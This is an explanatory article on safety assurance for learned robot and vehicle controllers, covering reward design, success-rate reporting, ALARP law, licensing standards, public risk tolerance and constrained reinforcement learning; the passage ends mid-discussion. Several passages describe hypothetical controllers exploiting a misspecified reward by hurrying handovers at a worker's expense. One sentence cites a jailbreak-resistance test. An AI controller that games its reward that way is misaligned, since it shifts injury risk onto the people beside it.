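# Safety assurance for learning-based controllers that work with people

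## Learning-based controllers and the people around them

A controller is the part of a machine that determines what the machine does next. It takes in measurements, such as camera images, joint angles or the force at a gripper, and sends commands to motors, brakes or valves, often many times a second. Engineers have traditionally written controllers by hand, and *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that most robots still follow fixed programs or a person's remote control through narrow, repetitive tasks. A learning-based controller is a program whose behaviour comes at least partly from training, on recorded data or by trial and error. Nobody wrote down the rule it follows, and usually nobody can work it out by reading the finished program.

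Safety assurance for these controllers means showing that the machines they control pose no unacceptable risk of injury to the people who share a workspace with them, wear them, ride in them or supervise them. This has become more urgent as machines leave the sites that used to contain them. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies on humanoid robots published between 2021 and 2025. Most dealt with physical safety, and the review found that key safety standards were not being adapted as fast as the technology was developing.

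### An arm that hands over parts

A robot arm might stand beside a car assembly line where a worker fits metal brackets to a door. The arm picks each bracket out of a bin and holds it out for the worker to take.

Engineers describe this job as a sequence of time steps. At step $t$, the controller observes the state $s_t$, meaning the positions of the arm, the bracket and the worker's hand, as far as the cameras show them. It chooses an action $a_t$, such as a small movement of each joint, and the world moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$. The controller chooses actions according to its policy, written $\pi(a|s)$, which gives the probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$.

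How good a policy is depends on the reward, a number that the training program computes after every step using a rule that somebody has to design. For the arm, the reward might be one point whenever the worker's hand closes on a bracket, minus a small deduction for every second that passes. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to increase the total reward over the long run. The arm tries fast, slow, high and low reaches, and the training program makes the moves that scored well more likely. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) recommends this method for problems with a clear goal but no obvious way to reach it. Supervised learning, the main alternative, uses examples that experts provide.

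That reward does not account for the worker's wrist or face. A policy that jabs the bracket into an open palm at full speed will outscore one that waits for the worker to look up, provided the worker still takes the bracket. The designer can subtract points for a collision or rule collisions out altogether, which are mathematically different approaches.

The worker can also teach the arm by showing it the job, which roboticists call learning from demonstration. Eder, Harper and Leonards (2014), in *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics*, list three ways to derive a policy from a demonstration. A program can learn directly which action goes with which observed state. It can learn a model of the world and a reward function, and derive the policy from those. Or it can learn the conditions that hold before and after each action, and use them to plan. Plain imitation often fails, so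 the program usually has to capture the aim of the task and find its own way to achieve it, commonly through reinforcement learning.

Learned policies now control much more than single arms. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* model controls machines from tabletop arms to whole humanoids, including hands with 22 degrees of freedom.

### Hazard, risk and assurance

Safety engineers use several common words in a strict sense. Harm is injury to a person or damage to a person's health. A hazard is anything that could cause harm, such as the arm's moving mass, the sharp edge of a bracket or a gripper that can trap a finger. Risk combines how probable a harm is with how severe it would be, so a likely bruise and a very unlikely skull fracture can rank close together. Residual risk is what remains after the engineers have applied all their protective measures, and it stays above zero as long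 as the arm moves near anyone. Assurance is the work of giving people justified confidence, through evidence, that the residual risk is acceptable. Verification checks that the system meets its written specification, for example that the arm keeps to a specified top speed of a quarter of a metre per second near a hand. Validation checks that a system built to that specification is right for its actual use, for example that this speed is slow enough for a worker in thick gloves who is looking the other way.

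Eder and colleagues point out that assurance also has a subjective side. A machine could be free of flaws and never hurt anyone, and people might still refuse to use it because nobody could show them this beforehand. They conclude that designers should use only mechanisms whose correct operation is easy to verify and validate, a requirement that large neural networks meet poorly.

The word "safe" can also mislead, because only some of its uses in the reinforcement learning literature concern injury. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez found four meanings there: consistent performance, respect for constraints, a reward that matches what people really want, and acceptance of human intervention. In one of their examples of a constraint, an electric car must reach a charging station before its battery runs out. A method that meets this constraint counts as safe in that literature, although a flat battery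 may not injure anyone.

### Taking down the fence

For decades, factories protected people from robot arms by keeping the arms in closed cells. Assurance meant showing that this isolation was effective: the mesh was high enough, the arm could not reach past it, and opening the gate cut the power. Eder and colleagues observe that showing this is usually much easier than showing that the robot itself is safe. Isolation also let designers treat performance as the key objective, because safety was not an essential part of how the robot operated.

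The fence also suits a learned policy because the fence's safety argument does not depend on the policy. An engineer could retrain the arm every night, and a bad result would break only brackets.

An arm that hands parts to a person cannot work this way, because it has to be within the person's reach. The evidence must instead concern the arm's behaviour: how fast it moves, how close it comes, how hard it presses if it touches someone, and how quickly it detects the contact. Eder and colleagues describe a task-by-task approach from an ISO specification then in preparation. Experts list the foreseeable hazards of a particular shared job, then set values such as a maximum speed and a minimum separation. If the risk is still too high, they change the tool, the workplace or the job.

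That procedure assumes that the hardware, software, workplace and task are all finalised before deployment, and that the assessors can predict the dangerous conditions in advance. A robot that learns new tasks from its operator on the factory floor breaks the first assumption, because the operator defines the task after the assessors have finished their work. Eder and colleagues conclude that both the learning process and each newly learnt task need assurance, and that some of the checking may have to move to run time, with a monitor that blocks behaviour outside set limits.

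Their position paper reports no experiment and, by their own account, raises more questions than it answers, so it rests on its reasoning. A manufacturer could answer the argument in part by stopping all learning before the arm ships. This restores the first assumption, since the assessors then have a finished program to examine. It does little for the second, because a frozen policy will still encounter workers, gloves and lighting that were absent from its training, and it is hard to predict what an arm following a learned rule will do then.

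Learning by trial and error is also a problem, because the robot must sometimes do the wrong thing and receive a low score for training to work. Eder and colleagues say that such mistakes cannot be tolerated when people are close by. The paper also discusses moving the early trials into a simulator, but developers then need an accurate model of the human as well as the robot, which is hard to build because people differ.

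Teaching by demonstration does not solve this problem. Eder and colleagues cite a 1997 experiment by Atkeson and Schaal, in which a robot learned to swing up a pendulum after a person demonstrated the task. The robot's hand moved quite differently from the person's because its grip and structure were different. A worker may therefore demonstrate a safe handover, and the robot may then perform a motion that nobody has assessed. The same worry applies when a policy moves between robots, so the safety assessment would need repeating for the new machine. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that Gemini Robotics 2, the predecessor of version 2.5, can adapt to a new machine in a few hours.

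### Who is near the machine

Engineers use the phrase "human in the loop" for people who are part of a system's operation, though these people face quite different dangers.

The worker who takes brackets from the arm is a co-worker, and the main danger is contact. How much a blow hurts depends on its force, its duration and the part of the body it hits. Eder and colleagues note that these vary greatly between tasks and between people, which limits how well one calculation can cover a whole workforce. They suggest that the robot may need a calibration phase with each new operator. The arm can also surprise co-workers, because people read meaning into movement. When a colleague hands something over slowly, it can mean that the object is hot or that the colleague is reluctant to let go. An arm that moves at the same speed whatever it is holding gives no such cue, and if it switches between tasks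 on its own, the worker has to guess what it will do next.

A wearer or patient cannot step away from the machine. Someone in a powered exoskeleton is strapped to it, so there is no separation distance to monitor and every command acts on a joint. A push at the wrong moment in a stride can cause a fall, and so can a missing push, so assurance has to cover what the machine fails to do as well as what it does. Many wearers are also already weak or injured.

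Passengers have agreed to the ride, though they have little say in how it goes, and they travel at the machine's speed. Bystanders, unlike passengers, have not agreed to any involvement with the machine. A bystander might be an electrician in a factory who walks behind the worker while the arm is swinging round, or a child on a street. Strictly speaking, bystanders are outside the loop. Nobody has trained them to deal with the machine, and the controller's training may not have included anyone like them.

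A supervisor watches the controller and can take over. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez describe people who sit between the program and its surroundings, giving feedback or replacing its actions. They regard some means of intervention, such as an emergency stop, as mandatory in every real application, but they do not think it makes a system safe by itself. Intervention depends on a person noticing a problem in time, perhaps after hours in which nothing went wrong. A supervisor in the driver's seat risks both injury and blame for reacting late, while a remote supervisor may risk only the blame.

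A person teaching a robot stands within its reach while the policy is at its worst. But teaching can also reduce the danger. Eder and colleagues discuss work by Thomaz and Breazeal in which a human teacher narrowed the robot's choices, for instance to actions involving one object, and the number of failed trials fell. They think a similar method could steer learning towards actions that meet safety requirements, once those requirements can be written in a usable form. A teacher's mistakes can also affect other workers. If the day shift teaches the arm to pass brackets at face height, the arm will pass them to the night shift the same way.

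One person often has several roles. A worker may teach a robot arm in the morning, take parts from it in the afternoon, and be responsible for the stop button all day. Evidence that taking parts from the arm is safe does not show that teaching it is safe.

### What a success rate leaves out

Developers publish a learned controller's success rate more often than any other figure. A prominent recent example is the 96% success rate of Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Parada announced on 10 November in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) describes the trial behind that figure. Apollo 2, a humanoid built by Apptronik, worked on live Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. It took metal brackets out of bins of loose parts and placed them in trays in the order that each vehicle needed.

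A 96% success rate is useful to a factory manager, but it is almost useless as a measure of safety because it counts only what happened to the bracket. In the other 4% of attempts, the robot may have put a part in the wrong slot or hit someone. An attempt can also count as a success even if the robot's elbow hit a passing worker before the bracket reached the right tray. Suppose two arms each complete 960 of 1,000 handovers, so both score 96%. One drops the other 40 brackets on the bench. The other drops 35, strikes the worker five times, and bruises a few knuckles during handovers that count as successes.

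The number of attempts also matters. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts, the length of the task or the pace of the line. Injuries should be far rarer than dropped parts, so it takes far more trials to see them. If a robot makes 100 attempts and hurts nobody, the true injury rate could still be as high as 3%, because a robot with that rate would complete 100 attempts without hurting anyone about one time in twenty ($0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$). At one bracket a minute, a 3% rate would mean about fourteen injuries in an eight-hour shift.

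DeepMind reported on safety separately. According to Infobae, its evaluations found that a method that reviews the robot's reasoning as it acts raised safe task completion by 33% near obstacles and 43% near people. This is much closer to what a co-worker would want to know, but Infobae gives only the increases, not the rates before and after. If 43% is a relative gain, the rate could have risen from 40% to 57% or from 65% to 93%, and those robots would be very different to work beside. "Safe completion" also seems to count a robot that stops harmlessly halfway the same as one that injures somebody, since neither has completed the task safely.

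DeepMind released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a test made up of disguised unsafe requests. Infobae puts the resistance of Gemini 4 Argon, the language model that oversees the robot's decisions, at 99.5%, while UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots* gives 98.8%. Both figures measure how often the system resists dangerous orders, so they don't cover most handovers, which begin with a harmless order.

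The 4% failure rate will probably persist for some time. Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, said that eliminating it would be difficult, UA.News reports, and Parada said that developers have to choose between the highest accuracy in particular situations and the ability to do many kinds of tasks. A 4% failure rate is acceptable on a production line if every failure is a misplaced bracket and somebody is there to move it. Whether a person can work next to the robot depends on what the failures are and on how the robot moved during the successful attempts.

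## The moral and legal case for putting safety first

Engineers and regulators usually set a limit on the danger to people and let the controller optimize speed and accuracy within it. A manufacturer could instead treat every failure of the bracket arm the same way, assigning a penalty to a misplaced bracket and a larger one to an injured hand, then training the controller to minimize the total penalty. Engineers and regulators usually reject this approach. Several arguments support setting a separate limit, but they don't all justify protecting the same people, and some support weaker conclusions than they first seem to.

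### Why an injury is not just another cost

Nobody can undo a serious injury such as the loss of an eye. By contrast, if a robot arm drops a bracket, someone can pick it up, and if a retrained policy turns out to be slow, an engineer can restore last week's version. This difference matters for controllers that learn, because trial and error works well only where errors are easy to reverse. But bruises heal, so the argument does not justify putting the avoidance of every light contact ahead of every gain in output. It also applies to deaths that a better machine would have prevented, since they are as permanent as deaths that a machine causes.

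The person at risk is also often not the person who gains. When a robot arm speeds up, the factory earns more, but the worker's hand is in more danger. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, call this risk transfer and object to it even where total harm falls. They cite Goodall's example of an automated car that kills 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians, which the public might find unacceptable even though 900 fewer people die. They see a similar transfer when a company exposes today's road users to extra danger so that its cars can learn, to the benefit of later road users. The argument is weak for someone in a powered exoskeleton, who both bears the risk and benefits from it. A wearer could sensibly accept a slightly higher chance of a fall to be able to climb stairs.

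Consent is also a concern, because bystanders have not agreed to the risk and the worker may have agreed only because refusing would have meant looking for another job. People who impose a risk on others without asking owe them a limit on its size, and a body accountable to those people should set the limit. A right to refuse every risk that somebody else creates would go too far. It would stop all traffic, including human drivers, since no pedestrian has agreed to each passing car.

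Weighing risk against money requires an exchange rate, and HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide that Britain's Health and Safety Executive wrote mainly for its new staff, likens the task to comparing apples and pears. Governments use such rates even though people can disagree about them. Economists estimate what people will pay for a small reduction in their chance of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay £20 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay £2 million to prevent one expected death. That sum is called the value of a statistical life for that group. It puts a price on small changes in risk spread over many people. It does not show how much money a particular worker would accept for the loss of a hand, and there may be no such amount. A reward that subtracts fifty points when the arm collides with something also contains an exchange rate, but a programmer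 probably chose it to make training work, and the worker has never seen it.

Finally, a designer who is allowed to trade safety for output will come under pressure to do so. Managers set weekly output targets and ask whether they are met, but nobody tracks a one-in-a-million injury that way. Koopman and Widen see something like this in the automated-vehicle industry, which they describe as minimising oversight and speeding up deployment in the name of saving lives. They point to a death during testing in 2018, much earlier than expected from human fatality rates, though one death is weak evidence of a general tendency. A hard limit does not remove the pressure, because managers can still press whoever sets the limit to relax it or to narrow the definition of "near a hand". But it does make the bargaining easier for an inspector or a union to see.

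All of these arguments assume that safety and performance are separate, which is only roughly true. An expert interviewed for *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) called safety non-negotiable, but added that passengers who find a car's behaviour uncomfortable may intervene and create a danger themselves. So a smooth lane change is partly a safety measure as well as a matter of comfort.

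### Gross disproportion

British law had a version of the safety-first rule long before learning-based controllers existed. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to keep the roof and sides of every underground travelling road secure. As CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017) explains, an owner who failed to do so could escape civil liability only by proving that it had not been "reasonably practicable" to prevent the failure. The Court of Appeal interpreted those words in *Edwards v National Coal Board* in 1949. Lord Justice Asquith held that the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner has a defence only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

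HSE builds its general test on that judgment. Employers must reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Suppose a safety measure costs $C$ and would prevent harm worth $B$ in money. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends the measure only if $B > C$. The ALARP test requires it unless

$$C > kB,$$

where $k$ is some number well above 1. HSE does not write the test this way and warns that no simple formula exists, but it does say that costs may exceed benefits by more when the initial risk is larger. Bampton (2025) notes that the guidelines demand gross disproportion in every case without defining "gross".

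Suppose a touch-sensitive skin for the arm costs £30,000 and would prevent injuries worth £20,000. It would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under ALARP the factory would very probably have to buy it, because a cost one and a half times the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. The factory also has the burden of proof, so a manager who wants to leave the skin off must show that the cost is far out of proportion to the benefit.

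ALARP falls well short of giving safety absolute priority over cost. Under lexicographic priority, where any gain in the first objective outranks every gain in the second, a firm would have to spend £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees. HSE gives that as an example of obvious gross disproportion, and contrasts it with spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people.

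In most workplaces nobody does this calculation. HSE's inspectors compare the employer's precautions with recognised good practice, and an employer who departs from it must show that the alternative works at least as well. A new technology may have no recognised good practice, so the employer must follow whatever partly applies and weigh the risk against the sacrifice. Learned controllers that share space with people are probably in this position, because Sárosi found that standards for humanoid robots lag behind the machines.

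HSE applies *Edwards* to the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. SHP Online's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* criticises this, pointing out that the case came before the Act and was a personal-injury claim, not a criminal case. HSE is reviewing its 2001 ALARP guidelines for inspectors.

International standards also treat safety as a matter of degree. The current edition of ISO/IEC Guide 51, which guides the committees that write technical standards, defines safety as freedom from risk that is "not tolerable", and bases what is tolerable on the context and society's current values. A machine can therefore be safe while some residual risk remains. It can also stop being safe without changing, if society no longer tolerates that risk.

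### Licensing an automated driver

Regulators have had to apply these ideas to learned controllers mostly in road vehicles. In Germany, the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) drew up twenty rules for the transport minister. A former constitutional judge chaired the commission, and its members included philosophers, lawyers, a bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen.

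The commission's second rule puts the protection of individuals ahead of "all other utilitarian considerations". It also says that a government may license automated driving only if it promises less harm than human driving, which the commission calls a positive balance of risks. These requirements are in tension, because the total risk can fall while some individuals become worse off. Other rules reduce this tension. People who create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who are not involved. In an unavoidable conflict, a car must damage property or hurt an animal if that prevents injury to a person. The commission accepted risks that technology cannot remove, provided the balance is positive. It allowed self-learning systems only if they make driving safer and meet the safety requirements for controlling the vehicle.

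Koopman and Widen think a positive risk balance is necessary but not enough. They imagine automated cars that halve road deaths, but every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. Few governments would let those cars stay on the road.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act requires ministers to write a statement of safety principles with two aims: automated vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and British roads should be safer with these vehicles than without them. The Act received Royal Assent on 20 May 2024, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), the consultation paper that contains the draft statement, explains that a careful and competent driver is better than the average one, because the average includes people who are drunk,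 tired or looking at their phones.

Under the draft's ten principles, a vehicle should obey traffic law, anticipate hazards, act predictably, take particular care around vulnerable people, and stay within the conditions its designers intended. The draft sets no numerical target. The department argues that early fleets will be too small to produce statistically significant results, that crash rates vary too much between types of road to give a simple benchmark, and that crash figures arrive only after the licensing decision. It plausibly assumes that vehicles which behave like careful and competent drivers will be as safe as those drivers. But the department itself says that automated vehicles may bring different kinds of risk, and a vehicle could pass a test of ordinary good driving and then crash in a way that no person would.

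Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence wanted a stricter standard. The department rejected this, partly because nobody had a measurable definition of a stricter standard, and partly because adopting one would go beyond a planned United Nations regulation and delay vehicles that could make roads safer. The consultation ran until 9 September 2026. Subject to its outcome, the statement is due to go before Parliament for approval in 2027, according to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026). Britain has the standard in statute, but ministers still lack the approved principles they need to apply it.

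### The cost of waiting

The department's worry about delay leads to the most serious objection to putting safety first. No machine that moves near people is free of risk, and HSE acknowledges in its guide that the only way to eliminate an activity's risk is to stop the activity. Societies accept some injuries in exchange for other benefits, and they put a price on small risks when they decide whether a crash barrier is worth its cost. On this view, a rule that safety comes before everything else is either impossible to follow or hides trade-offs that people make anyway. Where a machine would replace something more dangerous, a strict rule can also lead to deaths.

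Kalra and Groves, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, quantified that last point in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared allowing the sale of automated cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

As Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, explain, the user of their model supplies the assumptions: how much people will drive, how the safety of ordinary cars will change, how quickly automated cars will spread, how safe they are at first and later, and whether owners can upgrade old ones. The model then works out the deaths each year with and without automated cars. If the total distance that people travel stays the same in both cases, the lives saved in year $t$ come to roughly

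$$L_t = D_t \, f_t \, q_t,$$

where $D_t$ is the number of road deaths without automated cars, $f_t$ is the share of miles that automated cars drive, and $q_t$ is the fraction by which they are safer per mile.

Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios, and RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two. They differ mainly in the year when sales begin:

| | Early release | Late release |
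|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point, against human drivers | 10% better | about 90% better |
| Time until they drive 80% of US miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Cars released early reach the 90% mark in 2035. Waiting leads to about 520,000 more deaths, even though people adopt the cars released later more quickly. In every condition that Kalra and Groves explored, waiting led to more deaths in the long run or, at best, a comparable number.

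Very little of that gain comes from cars that are only 10% safer. About 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016. At that rate, cars that drove 80% of all miles and stayed 10% safer would save about 3,000 lives a year ($37{,}000 \times 0.8 \times 0.1$). At 90% safer they would save about 27,000. So the case for early release depends on the cars becoming much safer, and on their use speeding up that improvement. Kalra and Groves acknowledge that waiting might do little harm if cars could improve rapidly without widespread deployment, which they thought implausible. The model can't settle whether they are right, because the rate of improvement is an assumption that the user enters. RAND also disclosed that Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a robotics start-up he had co-founded, and stated that he had no influence on the work.

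A 10% threshold is also very hard to check before release. Koopman and Widen put the US death rate at about one per 74 million miles. For the same reason that 100 harmless attempts prove little about the arm, a fleet would have to drive about 222 million miles, three times that distance, without a death before its makers could be 95% confident that it was no worse. Showing a 10% improvement would take far more. The result also depends on which roads are compared. In Pennsylvania, the most dangerous type of road has about five times as many deaths per mile as the safest, so a company could make a mediocre car look excellent by keeping it on safer roads.

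Koopman and Widen add a subtler problem they call risk subsidy. Suppose automated cars have 10% fewer deaths than the general fleet, but the whole improvement comes from automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. Automated cars would look safer in this comparison even if the computer driver made each car more dangerous than it would be with a person driving. In *Selling AI*, Bailey and Erickson (2019) make a related political complaint that talk of the lives self-driving cars will save has largely silenced discussion of other ways to make roads safer. Putting emergency braking in more ordinary cars is an obvious example.

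The objection that delay does harm is weaker outside driving. Releasing the bracket arm a year later would mostly reduce output, unless the arm would take over work that is damaging people's backs. Delaying an exoskeleton, however, could deprive patients of a year of walking. Many machines would prevent little harm, so anyone who argues against waiting has to say what harm the machine would prevent.

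### How much safer people want the machines to be

Kalra conceded that a public backlash after one crash might halt the industry and lead to more deaths than caution would have, so she placed the right threshold somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect.

Surveys suggest that the public wants self-driving cars to be well over 10% safer than the average driver. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked 1,745 Americans what share of the average driver's accidents a ride-hailing car would have to avoid before they would ride in it. A random half answered about a self-driving car and the rest about a human driver. Only 11% of those asked about a self-driving car would accept one that was 10% safer than average. Half of all respondents thought that at least 66% of accidents would be avoided if everyone drove as they did, and those who rated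 their own driving higher required the car to be safer.

Shariff and colleagues then tried to lower the demand in an experiment with 1,925 people. They told half the participants that most people overrate their own abilities, including their driving. Those participants lowered their estimate of their own driving from about the 73rd percentile to the 61st, and they became less demanding of human drivers. Their demands on self-driving cars did not measurably change. Over the whole experiment, participants on average wanted a human driver to be safer than 68% of drivers and a self-driving car to be safer than 79%.

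Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, inferred a safety threshold from people's answers instead of asking for one. Their interviewers in China and South Korea presented risks of various sizes, such as one road death a year for every 10,000 people, and asked whether each was acceptable. Some participants judged these as risks of human driving and others as risks of self-driving, so nobody compared the two directly. The researchers then estimated the risk that a given share of each group would accept, and divided the figure for human driving by the figure for self-driving. For deaths, self-driving cars had to be 5.5 times as safe in South Korea and 4.7 times as safe in China. Only the South Korean figure is new, since the Chinese one comes from an earlier survey of 499 people by Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*.

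The same data give a reason not to turn such answers straight into law, because most participants presumably travel by road despite risks far above the level half of them would accept. In Korea, half the participants would accept a risk of death from human driving of about one in 100,000 a year, but the real risk was more than eight times as high. In China, the gap was about ninetyfold.

Suraci's *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* reports a December 2024 survey by DG Cities that asked 1,000 British people a question closer to the one in the Act. Only 3.7% would use an automated vehicle slightly less safe than a careful and competent driver, compared with 36.8% for one equally safe, 56.5% for one slightly safer, and about three in four for one much safer. So most people would be unwilling to use a vehicle that just met the standard in the draft principles. On average, respondents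 guessed that 11,402 people were killed or seriously injured on UK roads in 2023. The official figure was 29,711, so some of their caution may come from thinking that human drivers are safer than they are.

These findings all concern imaginary cars, and Shariff and colleagues note that real passengers often relax soon after setting off. Their question and Suraci's were also mainly about riding, which a person can decline to do. The answers don't show what a pedestrian would accept from a car carrying somebody else, or what a worker would accept from a robot arm.

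### Setting the limit and keeping to it

Kalra and Groves disagree with their critics about how much risk a government should allow, but none of them proposes that the car should decide this for itself while driving.

This suggests a reply to the objection. A regulator, acting for society, decides how much risk is tolerable, and may weigh lives, money and delay in doing so. The controller must stay within that limit and may not reweigh the risk from moment to moment. Speed limits already work this way. A council can consider both deaths and journey times when it sets a limit of 30 miles an hour for a street. A driver who is late may not decide to do 45, even on a day when the benefit really would outweigh the risk.

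The controller is poorly placed to redo the calculation. It has only its measurements and its reward, which reflect a worker's interests only as far as a programmer managed to include them, and the worker can't argue with it. Its errors can also repeat across a fleet, because every machine may run the same program. Koopman and Widen warn that a faulty software update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before anyone reversed it, whereas human drivers mostly make their mistakes one at a time.

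The reply works well against the charge that putting safety first is impossible or dishonest. People can follow the rule while accepting some risk and admitting that they have weighed it. *Edwards* and the British Act both allow residual risk, and in both cases people do the weighing before the work or the journey begins. The rule also allows early release. A car that went on sale at 10% safer than average could still have limits that it may not exceed to make a trip quicker.

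The case for putting safety first leaves open how strict the limit should be, and the harm caused by delay should carry full weight in that decision. The Department for Transport considered that harm when it rejected the stricter standard. Someone who gives more weight to pedestrians, who never consented to the risk, could reach the opposite conclusion from the same evidence.

The controller also has to weigh some harms itself, because a limit on danger to people does not help when every option endangers someone. The German commission held that no programmed choice between one life and another can be beyond ethical question, and it told designers to make cars drive defensively to avoid such situations. Yet it also said that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, and a car that follows such programming is weighing harms. An exoskeleton has a less serious version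 of this problem whenever its wearer stumbles, because a hard corrective push may strain the knee and a gentle one may not prevent the fall.

Fixed limits will sometimes be wrong, too. An arm limited to a quarter of a metre per second near a hand may be too slow to avoid a worker who trips towards it. Designers can write exceptions, but only for events they foresee. People who favour firm limits accept some bad outcomes like this because they expect a controller with discretion to cause more. That expectation could be wrong for a good enough controller.

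Regulators also mostly express risk as a rate, such as injuries per year or deaths per hundred million miles, while the controller chooses a movement many times a second. Suppose the tolerable level for the bracket arm is one minor injury in ten years. The arm could meet that limit by taking a very small risk all the time, or by taking almost no risk for months and then a large one on the afternoon before a big delivery. A worker on that shift would have good reason to say that the controller had reopened the decision after all. The arm may concentrate risk in this way if engineers write the limit as a cap on the total, but not if they write it as a condition on every movement.

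## What a reward penalty does and what a constraint does

Designers can write "don't hurt the worker" as a deduction from the reward for each injury, a cap on total injuries, or a condition on every movement. For a training program that optimises exactly what its designers wrote down, these are three different tasks.

### Five ways to write the requirement

Every version needs a reward and a measure of harm. Let $r_t$ be the arm's reward at step $t$, and let the cost $c_t$ be 1 if the arm injures someone at that step and 0 otherwise. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ means the average over all possible outcomes when the arm follows policy $\pi$. The discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count less than immediate ones.

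A penalty puts harm and reward on one scale:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t (r_t - \lambda c_t)\Big].$$

The designer chooses the weight $\lambda$. This version permits any injury that earns more than it costs.

A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, keeps two separate totals. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace the model to Eitan Altman's work of 1999. It maximises reward subject to a limit $d$ on expected cost:

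$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d.$$

This permits $d$ injuries on average, regardless of who suffers them. Because the formula discounts costs as well as rewards, it also favours delaying injuries. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an injury 500 steps from now counts for less than a 150th of an injury now.

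A designer can instead limit the probability that anything goes wrong during a shift of $T$ steps:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\big(s_t \text{ is unsafe for some } t \le T\big) \le \delta.$$

This permits a share $\delta$ of shifts to go wrong, however badly they do so.

The strictest common version applies at every step:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\big(c(s_t,a_t) \le \xi\big) = 1 \quad \text{for every } t.$$

Here $c$ is usually a measurement, such as the arm's speed near a hand, and $\xi$ is the maximum the designer allows. Kushwaha and colleagues give the torque on a robot's joints and the distance between cars as examples. The condition never allows $c$ to exceed $\xi$, even briefly, but it doesn't cover harm that the arm can do at a permitted speed.

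Lexicographic priority ranks policies by safety first and uses reward only to break ties:

$$\operatorname*{lex\,max}_\pi \; \Big(\mathbb{P}_\pi(\text{no injury}),\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]\Big).$$

It allows no extra risk in exchange for reward, however large, but it sets no upper limit on risk. If every available policy is dangerous, it selects the least dangerous one.

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, catalogue seven kinds of constraint and work out how they relate. One useful relation is

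$$\mathbb{P}(\text{any injury}) \le \mathbb{E}[\text{number of injuries}],$$

which holds because every shift with an injury adds at least one to the count. A designer who wants injuries in at most 1% of shifts can therefore cap the expected number at 0.01 per shift, without discounting. That is easier to optimise, though it may rule out some acceptable policies.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) points out that the two limits are still not equivalent. Suppose one arm injures a single worker in one shift out of 100, and a second arm has a fault that makes it injure ten workers in one shift out of 1,000. Both average 0.01 injuries per shift, so an expected-cost limit cannot distinguish them. A rule that at most 0.5% of shifts may include an injury rejects the first arm and allows the second, although many people would find the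 second more alarming.

### The price of an injury

Suppose that hurrying a handover earns the arm 0.5 more reward, and that the designer subtracts 1,000 for an injury, a penalty meant to be prohibitive. If hurrying raises the probability of injury by $p$, its expected gain is $0.5 - 1000p$, so the optimal policy hurries whenever $p$ is below 0.0005. At that threshold, 2,000 hurried handovers, a little over four shifts at one bracket a minute, cause one extra injury on average. The chance of at least one is $1 - 0.9995^{2000}$, or about 63%.

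The training has worked correctly here. The designer set an exchange rate of one injury for 2,000 quicker handovers, probably without doing the division.

If the training program had the exact value of every probability, raising the penalty to 1,000,000 would lower the acceptable risk to 0.0000005, or one injury in two million hurried handovers. Over 2,000 handovers, the expected number of injuries would fall from 1 to 0.001.

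But a learner has to estimate the probabilities from experience. Suppose hurrying adds a one-in-a-million risk of injury. The expected penalty is then 1 per handover, twice the gain, so the arm should not hurry. If the arm practises 100,000 hurried handovers, there is about a 90% chance that it injures nobody and estimates the penalty at zero. A single injury would raise the estimate to 10 per handover, ten times the true figure, so a sample of this size cannot give an estimate near 1.

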